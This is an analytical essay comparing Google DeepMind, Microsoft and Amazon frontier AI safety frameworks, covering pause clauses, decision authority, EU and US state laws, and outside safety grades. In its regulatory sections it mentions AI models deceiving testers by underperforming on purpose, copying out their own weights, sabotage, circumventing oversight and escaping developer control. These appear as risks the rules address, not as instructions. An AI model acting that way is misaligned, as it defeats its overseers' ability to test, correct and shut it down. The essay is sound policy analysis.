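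A company has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, because if it accepted no risk it could release almost nothing. A model that helps hospitals find flaws in their software, for example, will also help a few criminals. But the company has a conflict of interest when it makes this judgment, because it earns money from the release while other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Microsoft doesn't say whose benefits count or how to compare them with a small chance of disaster.

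Amazon's framework has no clause of this kind. Once a model has crossed a threshold, Amazon can't justify deploying it by citing a rival's weaker safeguards or the model's usefulness. It only has to show that its safeguards are "appropriate", a loose standard, but one that concerns the model itself. Amazon's ban covers less than Microsoft's or Google's but has fewer exceptions.

### Should a company wait for its competitors?

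Google writes that some of its measures will protect society only if "all relevant organizations" provide similar protection. It doesn't threaten to drop its own measures if others refuse, but it could cite this caveat and the clause on matching other companies' security to explain doing less than it recommends.

Google recommends security level 4 for models that can automate AI research. If three laboratories each had such a model protected at level 2, and one moved to level 4, thieves could still steal an equivalent model from either of the others. The laboratory that moved would have spent a great deal of money and slowed its own research, and the world would be only slightly safer. This is the best argument for clauses like Google's, and it also applies to pausing. If one company stops while the rest continue, a developer who cares less about safety may reach the same capabilities a few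 months later. In the essay that Gibson reprints, Amodei makes the related argument that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers.

The same example also shows that the clause sets no minimum, because it tells each laboratory to match the others. Each of the three can point to the other two and call its security adequate, so all of them satisfy the clause while none follows the recommendation. They could do the same if all three were at level 1. Hassabis has warned of this kind of "race to the bottom".

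The argument about thieves is also weaker for a company in the lead. If Google's model is clearly the most capable, a thief can't steal an equivalent elsewhere, and Google has no comparable rival model to match. For loss of control, one company's restraint has some value whatever the others do, because it removes one system that might escape and cause a catastrophe, though another company's system still could.

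A company that acts first can sometimes influence others, at least in what they say. Amodei's essay led several rivals to voice support for a slower pace within a day. Gibson also reports that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards, without waiting for an agreement. The delay shows that companies have some room to slow down despite competition, but not that they would accept an open-ended pause, which is a much bigger sacrifice than a short delay to one product.

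Public support for a slowdown is also limited. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026) appeared four days after Amodei's essay. If a coordinated pause needs every major developer, a few refusals would prevent it, and a company that promised to pause only if the others did would never have to.

### Who decides

A rule about stopping also needs someone with the authority to stop, ideally someone who won't suffer for doing it.

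Microsoft gives the final decision on deployment to the Executive Officers responsible for its AI governance programme, "or their delegates". They receive the ratings from before and after the safeguards and a written recommendation. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out everything the model can do. This duty is valuable because a weak test is the easiest way to get a model approved. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, and employees can report concerns anonymously. But Microsoft doesn't name the officers' positions, and the option to delegate makes it harder to know who would answer for a bad decision. It also doesn't say who would order a pause in *development*, as the officers' stated role is to approve or reject deployment.

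Amazon is more specific about who is told when a model exceeds a threshold. The evaluators report to the senior vice president for the team that developed the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the plan for safeguards, approves the safeguards and makes a "go/no-go decision". The senior vice president is presumably now Peter DeSantis, whose job is also to deliver competitive models. At least one recipient, the Chief Security Officer, isn't responsible for the launch. But "senior leadership" could mean Jassy alone or a dozen executives, and Amazon doesn't explain what happens if they disagree.

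Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". It describes its governance as well established, with clearly defined responsibilities and legal, compliance and safety reviews, but the framework doesn't identify who holds those responsibilities. The same function can approve a small external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, before the full capability assessment. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommends clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

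The vagueness about who decides has mattered more since August 2026, when Hassabis, who has said he would support a pause, handed the laboratory's daily operations to Kavukcuoglu. Either of them, Pichai, or a committee that includes none of the three might make the final decision on a dangerous model.

At all three companies, outside evaluators can test a model or advise on its risks, but they have no vote on whether to stop it. Only employees make that decision, and they work for a company that wants to sell the model.

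| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders on stopping** | Hassabis would support a pause if others paused too | Suleyman would stop work on a system that might "run away from us" | Garman thinks good engineering might include halting new models; the company did not call for a slowdown |
| **Release of a model over a threshold** | Only once the residual risk is acceptable | Only at low or medium risk after safeguards | Only with appropriate safeguards |
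| **Internal use** | Same test as release for high-risk uses, but only at the AI research and misalignment levels | No separate rule; the general promise to pause may apply | No rule |
| **Further development** | Can continue without acceptable deployment safeguards, if security is adequate | Pauses if Microsoft can't sufficiently mitigate a risk | No rule |
| **Other grounds for going ahead** | Security that matches other companies'; benefits of open weights; for misuse, rivals' weaker safeguards | None that excuse a "high" rating, though existing tools can lower the rating | None once a model crosses a threshold |
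| **Who decides** | "The appropriate governance function" | Executive Officers or their delegates, for deployment | Senior leadership, after a report to the model team's senior vice president, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel |

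## What the law required the frameworks to say

Google wrote about misaligned models in its framework before any law required it to. Microsoft added loss of control to its framework seven months after new European rules called for developers to assess it. Amazon has signed up to the same rules, but its published framework still doesn't mention loss of control.

Three sets of rules now shape the frameworks: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The rules differ in how much they cover loss of control and in how much information the public can see.

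### The European Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does so. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published on 10 July, sets out these duties in detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first 26 signatories.

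Signatories must assess four risks for every covered model: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible causes. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this compulsory list as an advance on companies' existing practice.

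A company also has to set risk tiers for each of the four. According to the passage METR quotes, the tiers must be "measurable" and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. In the framework, the company should estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

Several other duties bear on misalignment:

- Testers have to use methods that reduce the chance of a model deceiving them, for instance by doing badly on purpose.
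- Independent outsiders have to test for each systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.
- Security measures have to protect against sabotage by models and against models copying out their own weights. The Code treats both as insider threats.
- If a model copies out its own weights, the company has five days from learning of it to report the incident.

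The public may see little of what a framework says. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, but they have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The underlying rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

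### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) limits "catastrophic risk" to the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. One of the causes it covers is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The European definition has no such minimum. If a model escaped and then did nothing, the European definition would count that as loss of control, but California's law would count the risk as catastrophic only if harm on that scale was foreseeable. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, complains that policymakers are acting on loss of control without a shared understanding of the term.

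SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics. Two of these are how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they manage the risks of using models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. They must report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

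California lets each company set its own thresholds, but can fine a company that breaks its own framework. This gives voluntary promises some legal force. It also gives lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague, because a company can't be fined for breaking a commitment that isn't in its framework.

New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies most of this, including the phrase about evading control. The main differences are that it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requires large developers to register with a new state office. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*,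 2026). Illinois has since passed a similar law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| **Loss of control** | One of four risks to assess for every covered model | A catastrophic risk if mass casualties or $1 billion of damage is foreseeable | Same as California |
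| **What to publish** | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | The framework, and a report with each new model | Same as California |
| **Reporting serious incidents** | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Enforcer** | The Commission's AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office for registration |
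| **Largest penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **Start** | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

For a company with annual revenue of $400 billion, the maximum European fine would be $12 billion, which is 12,000 times the Californian fine for one violation.

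### Lining up the dates

A law is enough to explain why a company mentioned loss of control if the company did so only after the law required it. Something else must have contributed to any earlier mention, although the company may have anticipated the law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Google mentions "misaligned AI" as future work |
| November 2024 | First draft of the EU Code, which already includes loss of control |
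| 4 February 2025 | Google adds a section on deceptive alignment |
| February 2025 | Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks without misalignment or loss of control |
| 10 July 2025 | Final EU Code |
| 1 August 2025 | All three companies are on the list of signatories |
| 22 September 2025 | Google labels its misalignment section "illustrative only" |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
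| 19 December 2025 | New York's governor signs the first version of the RAISE Act |
| February 2026 | Microsoft adds loss of control |
| 17 April 2026 | Google adopts a misalignment threshold with consequences |

Google published its section in February 2025, five months before the final Code, so no law required it, but Google could have anticipated one. Loss of control was still in the Code's third draft, of March 2025. It is also one of the four risks in METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample document based mainly on that draft. Governments had already been asking for something similar. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed loss of control among the risks the summit would discuss.

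Microsoft and Amazon faced the same drafts and requests, though, and published their frameworks in the same month as Google's second version. Only Google included misalignment. Shared outside pressure can't explain that difference, so the cause is probably internal. Google's leaders may have cared more, or its safety researchers may have had more influence. Google may also have had the most capable models of the three and so met the problem first.

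The law also doesn't explain why Google weakened the section in September 2025, seven weeks after it signed the Code. One possible explanation is SB 53, which had passed California's legislature and was awaiting Newsom's signature. Labelling a section "illustrative only" avoids making a promise that a company could be fined for breaking. This is a guess, and Google's next change counts against it, because the company made its misalignment rules firmer in April 2026, when SB 53 was already in force.

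Of the versions of Google's framework, the April one best fits the timing of the law. It came less than four months before European enforcement was due to begin, and it added a process for deciding when the risk from misalignment is acceptable. The Code requires such a process for every identified risk, and the September version had none for misalignment. The Future of Life Institute also links the fuller frameworks from Google DeepMind and four other developers to approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU.

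The Code may also explain why Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon went further than its own framework. The report covers the Code's four compulsory risks and uses the Code's term "loss of control". The Code also calls for testing that brings out a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, so Google is probably less free to stop assessing propensities than its framework suggests. But the Code calls for independent testing of each risk, and the report documents this less clearly for loss of control than for misuse.

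### Microsoft's change log

Microsoft is open about the influence of the law. In the change log of its February 2026 framework, Microsoft describes the new version as an update "following finalization" of the EU Code, the RAISE Act and California's act. The first change it lists is the addition of harmful manipulation and loss of control. (New York's law was not quite final, since the governor signed the amended text the following month.)

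The wording points to the Code in particular. Microsoft's definition of loss of control uses the Code's three verbs (direct, modify and shut down) in the same order. Its definition of manipulation also follows the Code's closely.

Microsoft's update looks more like an effort to work through a regulator's list than a response to Suleyman's essay on humanist superintelligence, though the essay appeared three months earlier and may also have contributed. The essay was about control, so if it had been the main cause, one would expect Microsoft to do more about loss of control than about manipulation. Instead, Microsoft added both at the same time, and only manipulation came with a rule already in force.

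Microsoft's published framework also seems to fall short of the Code, since it has no measurable tiers for loss of control. The AI Office may have a fuller version. Microsoft may also have had no model in February large enough for the duty to apply, though that defence has been weaker since the company announced MAI-Base-2.

Microsoft moved from discussing its framework every six months to once a year "to align with regulatory obligations". California and New York require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft's earlier schedule exceeded the legal minimum.

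The scope of Microsoft's framework now largely follows the law, so if lawmakers broaden their definition of a frontier model, the framework will cover more models even if Microsoft doesn't revise it. It may cover fewer if they narrow the definition or repeal the laws.

### Does Amazon's published text comply?

Amazon describes its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* as a "living document", but the published text predates all three sets of rules. It covers two of the four risks that the Code requires companies to address, weapons and cyberattacks, but omits manipulation and loss of control.

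Whether this matters legally depends first on the size of Amazon's models. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so Ergo would reach it with about 30 trillion training tokens, compared with 300 trillion for California's. Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1, a smaller model, on more than 30 trillion. Ergo is quite likely to fall under the European rules, and as a new model released in December 2026, it would have no grace period. In that case, the Code required Amazon to have an up-to-date framework at least two weeks before the release.

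Amazon's published framework does not by itself meet the Code's requirements, but Amazon could still be complying. It may have given the AI Office a second, fuller document that includes loss of control, and the Code would not necessarily require it to publish a summary. In its report to the OECD, Amazon mentions working with outside partners on "updated Critical Capability Thresholds", so revised thresholds may exist.

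This explanation would be weaker under California's SB 53, which requires companies to publish the framework itself, apart from redactions they justify. Amazon's framework has no rules on internal use, so it would probably not meet the law's requirement to address models that circumvent oversight. But Amazon may have no model large enough for the law to apply.

Amazon and Microsoft both signed the Code, but only Microsoft changed its public framework to match. This suggests that adding the material publicly was partly Microsoft's choice, even though the Code is enough to explain what it added. A company can also come to believe in a rule it adopted for legal reasons, and the dates can't show whether that has happened.

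### What the companies asked lawmakers for

A company's lobbying is a useful check on its leaders' calls for regulation because it concerns actual bills. A day after the Code was published, Google had not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. The same report quotes CCIA Europe, a trade group that represents Amazon and Google among others, calling the Code's demands "disproportionate". Google signed within three weeks but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Brad Smith said in July that Microsoft would probably sign.

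California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, was stricter than SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and, from 2028, to undergo outside audits. An analysis for the California State Assembly described it as a response to dangers including "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". Google wrote to legislators to object. Microsoft and Amazon were less visible in that dispute. After Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he convened a group of experts whose recommendations led to SB 53. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel".

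The companies' position on whether federal law should override state AI rules is harder to reconcile with what their leaders say about AI risk. In March 2025, Google asked the White House to support a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. In December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

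A company can want a single national rule and still want it to be strict. Hassabis's proposed standards body would be national, and filling in similar forms for several states adds little safety. But the ten-year ban came with no federal safety law. It would have lasted until 2035, about five years after both Hassabis and Pichai expect AGI, and it would probably have blocked the state laws that now require companies to publish these frameworks. The ban is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's complaint that society isn't giving itself enough time. However, he published that complaint and his proposal for a standards body a year later, so Google's position may have changed.

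Microsoft's lobbying is also hard to reconcile with its 2023 call for compulsory safety brakes and with Suleyman's earlier support for licensing. Views within the company differed, since Eric Horvitz publicly criticised the proposed ban on state rules at about the time lobbyists were promoting it.

Amazon's lobbying is easier to reconcile with its leaders' statements. Its leaders have called for developers to test their models rigorously but have seldom asked governments to require such testing.

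## How much a framework reveals about what executives believe

A frontier safety framework is usually weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe, but some clauses are much better evidence than others. A clause is most informative when no law required it, the company gives something up by adopting it, and a leader helped shape it. Google's February 2025 section on deceptive alignment comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Microsoft's entry on loss of control is much less informative because new laws are enough to explain it.

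Readers commonly interpret these documents in one of three ways. Some take them as evidence that the company believes the danger is real, since it wouldn't accept burdensome rules about a danger it thought imaginary. Others attribute them to legal duty and public relations. Still others think they reflect the views of the safety staff and reveal little about what the chief executive believes.

### Rules that cost something

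Adopting a safety framework suggests that executives believe AI poses a danger, because they would otherwise have little reason to accept a framework's burdens. The company has to pay for tests, may have to delay a product, and gives critics a standard to hold it to. Google acknowledged such drawbacks from the start, when Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that stronger safeguards "may also slow down the rate of innovation" and make new capabilities less widely accessible.

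In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained why cost matters. In one of his examples, some job applicants produce work worth 1 and others produce work worth 2. Employers can't tell them apart, but they can see how much education each applicant has. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones only 0.5, because studying is easier for them.

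Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the education, while a more productive applicant would spend only 0.75, so they do. Employers can then tell from applicants' education who is productive, even if nobody learned anything useful. But if employers asked for only 0.8 units, both groups would find it worth getting, and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

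So a signal has to be harder to send for people who lack the quality than for people who have it. A promise to stop developing a model that can't be made safe may meet this condition. Executives who think such a model could cause a catastrophe would want to stop anyway, so they give up little by promising, while those who think the danger is science fiction would expect the promise only to lose them sales. A promise to run a few more benchmarks is closer to the 0.8 units of education, since either kind of executive would be willing to make it.

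By this standard, Microsoft's promise to pause development reveals more about what executives believe than any other clause in the three documents, at least on paper. Many other clauses commit the company to less because they allow exceptions. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon among six developers whose frameworks indicate that they consider a model's risk relative to competitors' models. A company that can relax its precautions when its rivals do gives up less by promising them, so outsiders learn less from the promise, even though GovAI thinks it is often right to ask how much risk a model adds.

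### Law and reputation

A framework may reveal little about what executives believe, because all three companies had good reasons to publish one whatever their leaders thought. Governments asked for one in Seoul, and Amazon opens its framework by citing the commitment it made there. Laws in Europe and the United States then made such documents compulsory for developers of the largest models.

Reputation matters too. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* calls trust "a key adoption enabler" and describes products that let customers monitor AI agents, approve their actions and revoke their access. A company that sells such products benefits from looking careful. When Amazon joined the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, the Forum published a statement from David Zapolsky, Amazon's senior vice president for global public policy.

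In the same report, Microsoft writes that it updated its framework "to address loss of control risks". The update consisted of a definition and a note that Microsoft is researching how to test for these risks. The sentence in the report isn't false, but a customer who read only the report would probably expect more.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal rules because outsiders expect them, not because the rules help with the work. When the rules would get in the way, the organisation keeps them on paper and carries on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling needn't be dishonest, since the people who write the rules may sincerely hope that others will follow them.

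AI developers show signs of this. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, notes in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was a milder case.

But in several cases companies have done more than their rules strictly required. Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon's propensities, for example, and Amazon strengthened its safeguards against radiological weapons. Meyer and Rowan's theory doesn't predict this, but a fear of lawsuits would explain it, because it encourages companies to promise less than they mean to do. Some of the vague language in these documents may therefore hide good practice.

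Google's April 2026 revision is also hard to explain as public relations, because Google did little to publicise it. It was the first version to attach consequences to a misalignment threshold, but according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it is the only one published without a press release. Google added a short note to its post from the previous September, and the note doesn't mention misalignment. Legal duty could still explain the revision, since a regulator reads the document whether or not the company publicises it.

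### The people who write the documents

A chief executive may never have read their company's framework closely. The names attached to the documents give some idea of who shaped them:

| Document | People named |
|---|---|
| Google 1.0, May 2024 | Anca Dragan, Helen King and Allan Dafoe announced it; Google's Frontier Safety Team coordinated the work |
| Google 2.0, February 2025 | Five developers, working under nine leaders, including Demis Hassabis |
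| Google 3.0, September 2025 | Four Flynn, Helen King and Anca Dragan announced it |
| Google 3.1, April 2026 | No new announcement, only the added note |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | No authors; the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews any change before the company adopts it |
| Amazon, February 2025 | No authors; Amazon thanks METR for its feedback |

Most of these people work on safety, responsibility or policy. King, who spoke to Semafor about version 2.0, was then Google DeepMind's senior director of responsibility. Dragan and Amazon's Pieter Abbeel co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper that warned of losing control of AI. The simplest explanation for why Google DeepMind's framework covers misalignment may be that people like Dragan worked on it.

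The companies' broader reports on responsible AI come from similar offices. Laurie Richardson, a vice president for trust and safety, signed Google's report (2026). Teresa Hutson and Natasha Crampton signed the foreword to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), and Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, signed the next one alone. Mustafa Suleyman runs a different part of Microsoft. This division of labour could explain why Microsoft's framework follows the wording of the EU's Code of Practice so closely and has so little in common with Suleyman's essay.

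SaferAI's researchers similarly suggest that current frameworks are more useful to a company's own staff, who are still learning to manage the risks, than to outsiders trying to hold the company to account.

Even if a framework mainly reflects the views of a company's safety staff, leaders choose those staff, pay them and can overrule them. An executive who thought misalignment was nonsense could have stopped Google's safety researchers from publishing a section on it. The section's publication shows at least that nobody senior objected strongly enough to block it.

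There is better evidence for version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. The company states that five people developed it "under the leadership of" nine others, including Hassabis, and thanks Shane Legg and James Manyika for substantial contributions. Hassabis, Legg and Manyika had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The credit could be a courtesy to the head of the laboratory, and it doesn't show which passages Hassabis read. Still, this version was the first to cover deceptive alignment, five months before Hassabis discussed loss of control with Lex Fridman. Google's announcement doesn't name Sundar Pichai, and neither Microsoft's framework nor Amazon's names an executive whose public remarks can be compared with it in this way.

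### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how much each explanation matters. All the numbers here are invented.

If the leaders of 100 out of 200 AI companies take loss of control seriously, an outsider who knows nothing else about one of these companies should put the chance that its leaders do at 50%.

Now suppose that no law mentions loss of control. Of the 100 companies with serious leaders, 60 put a clause about it in their frameworks. Of the others, 15 do, perhaps to impress someone. That makes 75 companies with the clause, and 60 of them have serious leaders. An outsider who sees the clause should therefore raise their estimate from 50% to 80%:

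60 ÷ (60 + 15) = 0.80

Then a law requires the clause. Nearly everyone complies, so 90 of the serious companies have it and so do 80 of the others. The same clause, word for word, now raises the estimate only to 53%:

90 ÷ (90 + 80) ≈ 0.53

The same calculation applies to the view that staff write the documents. If safety researchers add the clause almost regardless of what their leaders think, the clause might appear at 60 of the serious companies and 50 of the others. The estimate then rises to about 55%.

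| Why the clause might be there | Serious leaders (of 100) | Other leaders (of 100) | Chance leaders are serious, if the clause is there | Chance if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company chose to add it | 60 | 15 | 80% | 32% |
| The law requires it | 90 | 80 | 53% | 33% |
| Staff add it whatever leaders think | 60 | 50 | 55% | 44% |

Serious leaders are four times as likely as other leaders to produce a voluntary clause, but only 1.125 times as likely to produce a compulsory one, so a voluntary clause is much stronger evidence that leaders are serious. The conclusion also depends on the reader's initial estimate. A sceptic who began by putting the chance that the leaders were serious at 20% would raise it only to 50% after seeing the voluntary clause.

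A compulsory clause reveals almost nothing when it is present, but its absence lowers the estimate to 33% (last column), because a company that omits something the law requires is probably not very interested in it.

Google's February 2025 section on misalignment belongs mostly in the first row, because the timing of the laws doesn't explain why Google included misalignment when Microsoft and Amazon left it out. The true figure is probably somewhat lower than 80%, though, because Google could see the EU's Code coming and its safety researchers had more influence than most. Microsoft's February 2026 entry belongs in the second row and should hardly change anyone's opinion of Microsoft's leaders.

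Amazon's omission is harder to place. Its framework is older than the laws, so the first row might seem to apply, and the estimate would fall to 32%. But at that time few companies had such a clause. Even by December 2025, METR found misalignment or loss of control named in only three of twelve frameworks. So 60 in 100 is probably too high for early 2025, even among companies whose leaders were worried. If only 25 of the serious companies and 6 of the others had the clause, a company without it would still have a 44% chance of having serious leaders:

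75 ÷ (75 + 94) ≈ 0.44

Including a clause that few other frameworks contain is strong evidence of what a company's executives believe. Omitting such a clause is only weak evidence, so Amazon's omission in February 2025 was not very revealing. It becomes more revealing each year Amazon leaves the text unchanged, because more of its competitors have added the clause.

### Speeches have audiences too

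Speeches, like frameworks, are imperfect evidence of what executives believe, because executives also use them to address regulators, investors, customers and people they hope to hire. A grave warning can make a company look responsible, and can also advertise how powerful its products are.

A speech is also what economists call "cheap talk". Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a speaker who knows the truth and a listener who has to act on what the speaker says but can't check it. The speaker can make one claim as easily as another. If the two want the same thing, the speaker can simply tell the truth. But if the speaker always wants a somewhat stronger reaction than the listener would choose, the listener has to allow for exaggeration and can no longer believe precise statements. Only broad categories such as "low" and "high" still carry information.

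In Crawford and Sobel's main example, the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. If the speaker wants a reaction that is too strong by a quarter of the scale or more, no message carries any information.

This is another reason not to expect much from a leader's p(doom). Even if an executive had a figure in mind, listeners would have trouble interpreting it. Hassabis has said he chooses some of his graver phrases to provoke urgency, which is the situation in the model, though governments that share his aims can still learn something from what he says.

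Suppose 70 of the 100 serious leaders give a grave speech about losing control of AI, and 40 of the other 100 do too because it suits them. Such a speech then raises the estimated chance that a leader is serious from 50% to about 64%. It is much weaker evidence than a voluntary clause.

If the same company has both the speech and the voluntary clause, the estimate rises to about 88%:

(0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.875

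This is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If a leader gives the speech and approves the clause for the same reason, such as wanting to influence a new law, treating them as separate evidence counts one motive twice.

A statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's interests. In the essay announcing a team to build a superintelligence, Suleyman wrote that nobody had given him a reassuring answer about how to control one. This was awkward to tell investors and recruits, though it also helped set Microsoft apart from its rivals. Pichai's remark that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high" benefited Google even less. It was brief and general, but he had no obvious reason to say it unless he believed it.

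### What outside graders have found

Several groups have graded AI companies on safety, which gives a partial check on both the speeches and the documents.

SaferAI's researchers scored only the text of the frameworks. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them and how it governs the process. One or two researchers first scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, and two others reviewed the scores. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

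| | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon | Median of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22% | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 13% | 16% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 27% | 28% | 23% | 21% |
| Governance | 12% | 25% | 21% | 20% |
| **Overall** | **20%** | **18%** | **18%** | **18%** |

The overall scores are too close to rank the three companies. If every criterion counted equally, raising one score from 25% to 50% would raise a company's total by about 0.4 points, so five such changes in judgement would close the gap between Google and the other two.

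The scores for separate areas are more useful. Google did best at identifying risks, and was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four of the risk domains that SaferAI suggests. The researchers also gave it credit for dividing loss of control into levels of instrumental reasoning, though Google has since dropped those levels. It did worst on governance, where its framework doesn't say who makes decisions. Microsoft did better on governance than on identifying risks. It would probably do better on identification now, because its February 2026 update, which came after the scoring, added loss of control and a section on how the company looks for new risks.

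The researchers call the whole industry's safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically describe open research problems instead of measures they would take, so it is hard to tell whether a company's leaders don't care or its staff don't yet know what to write.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, looked at what companies did as well as what they had written. In July 2025 it gave Google DeepMind 21% and Microsoft 3%. It didn't score Amazon. On preventing a model from scheming against its developers, Google DeepMind got 8%, the highest of the seven companies, and Microsoft got 2%. On supporting safety research, Google DeepMind got 56% and Microsoft got 15%.

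By this measure, two companies that looked almost equal on paper differed widely in practice. This supports the view that Google cared more about the problem than Microsoft did at the time. But Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had limited the models Microsoft could build, so it had fewer frontier models to test.

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. It gathered public evidence and sent the companies a survey, which Google DeepMind answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their letter grades. It picked companies largely by how capable their models were, so the absence of Microsoft and Amazon isn't a judgement on their safety.

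Google DeepMind came third with a C, or 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0:

- B− for sharing information
- C+ for assessing risks
- C for its safety framework, and another C for current harms
- C− for governance
- D for "existential safety", which covers its plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI

Only Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher than the D, with a D+ each. The reviewers found that even these three companies had no explicit strategy, but ranked them above the rest mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers.

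The institute's reviewers saw the gap between leaders' words and companies' conduct most clearly at Google DeepMind and xAI. They contrasted what Hassabis conveys in public with how Google behaves politically, and called the company "largely uncooperative on policy". Google's lobbying record lends this some support.

This finding doesn't show that Hassabis is insincere. He ran a laboratory inside a much larger company and may have had little say over what its lobbyists asked for. The finding is stronger evidence about Google than about any one person there. That distinction matters when predicting what the company will do, because the framework binds Google and not Hassabis.

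#### The graders' own commitments

The graders aren't neutral, and they have mostly been open about it. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third of the twelve with 24%. The grading criteria come from a scheme that Siméon Campos, one of the paper's authors, had proposed with others, so to some extent companies scored well by resembling SaferAI's proposal.

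The Future of Life Institute works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and campaigns on AI. Its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether the company supported the October 2025 call to ban superintelligence. A company that sincerely disagrees with a ban therefore loses credit for saying so. One of the seven reviewers, David Krueger, initiated the extinction statement that Hassabis signed, and another runs an advocacy group.

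The grades may still be right despite these commitments, since people who worry about a danger are often the ones who study it. But the graders are probably stricter than average about loss of control. The assessments also overlap more than they seem to. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's records to grade research, so agreement among all three about Google would be weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations.

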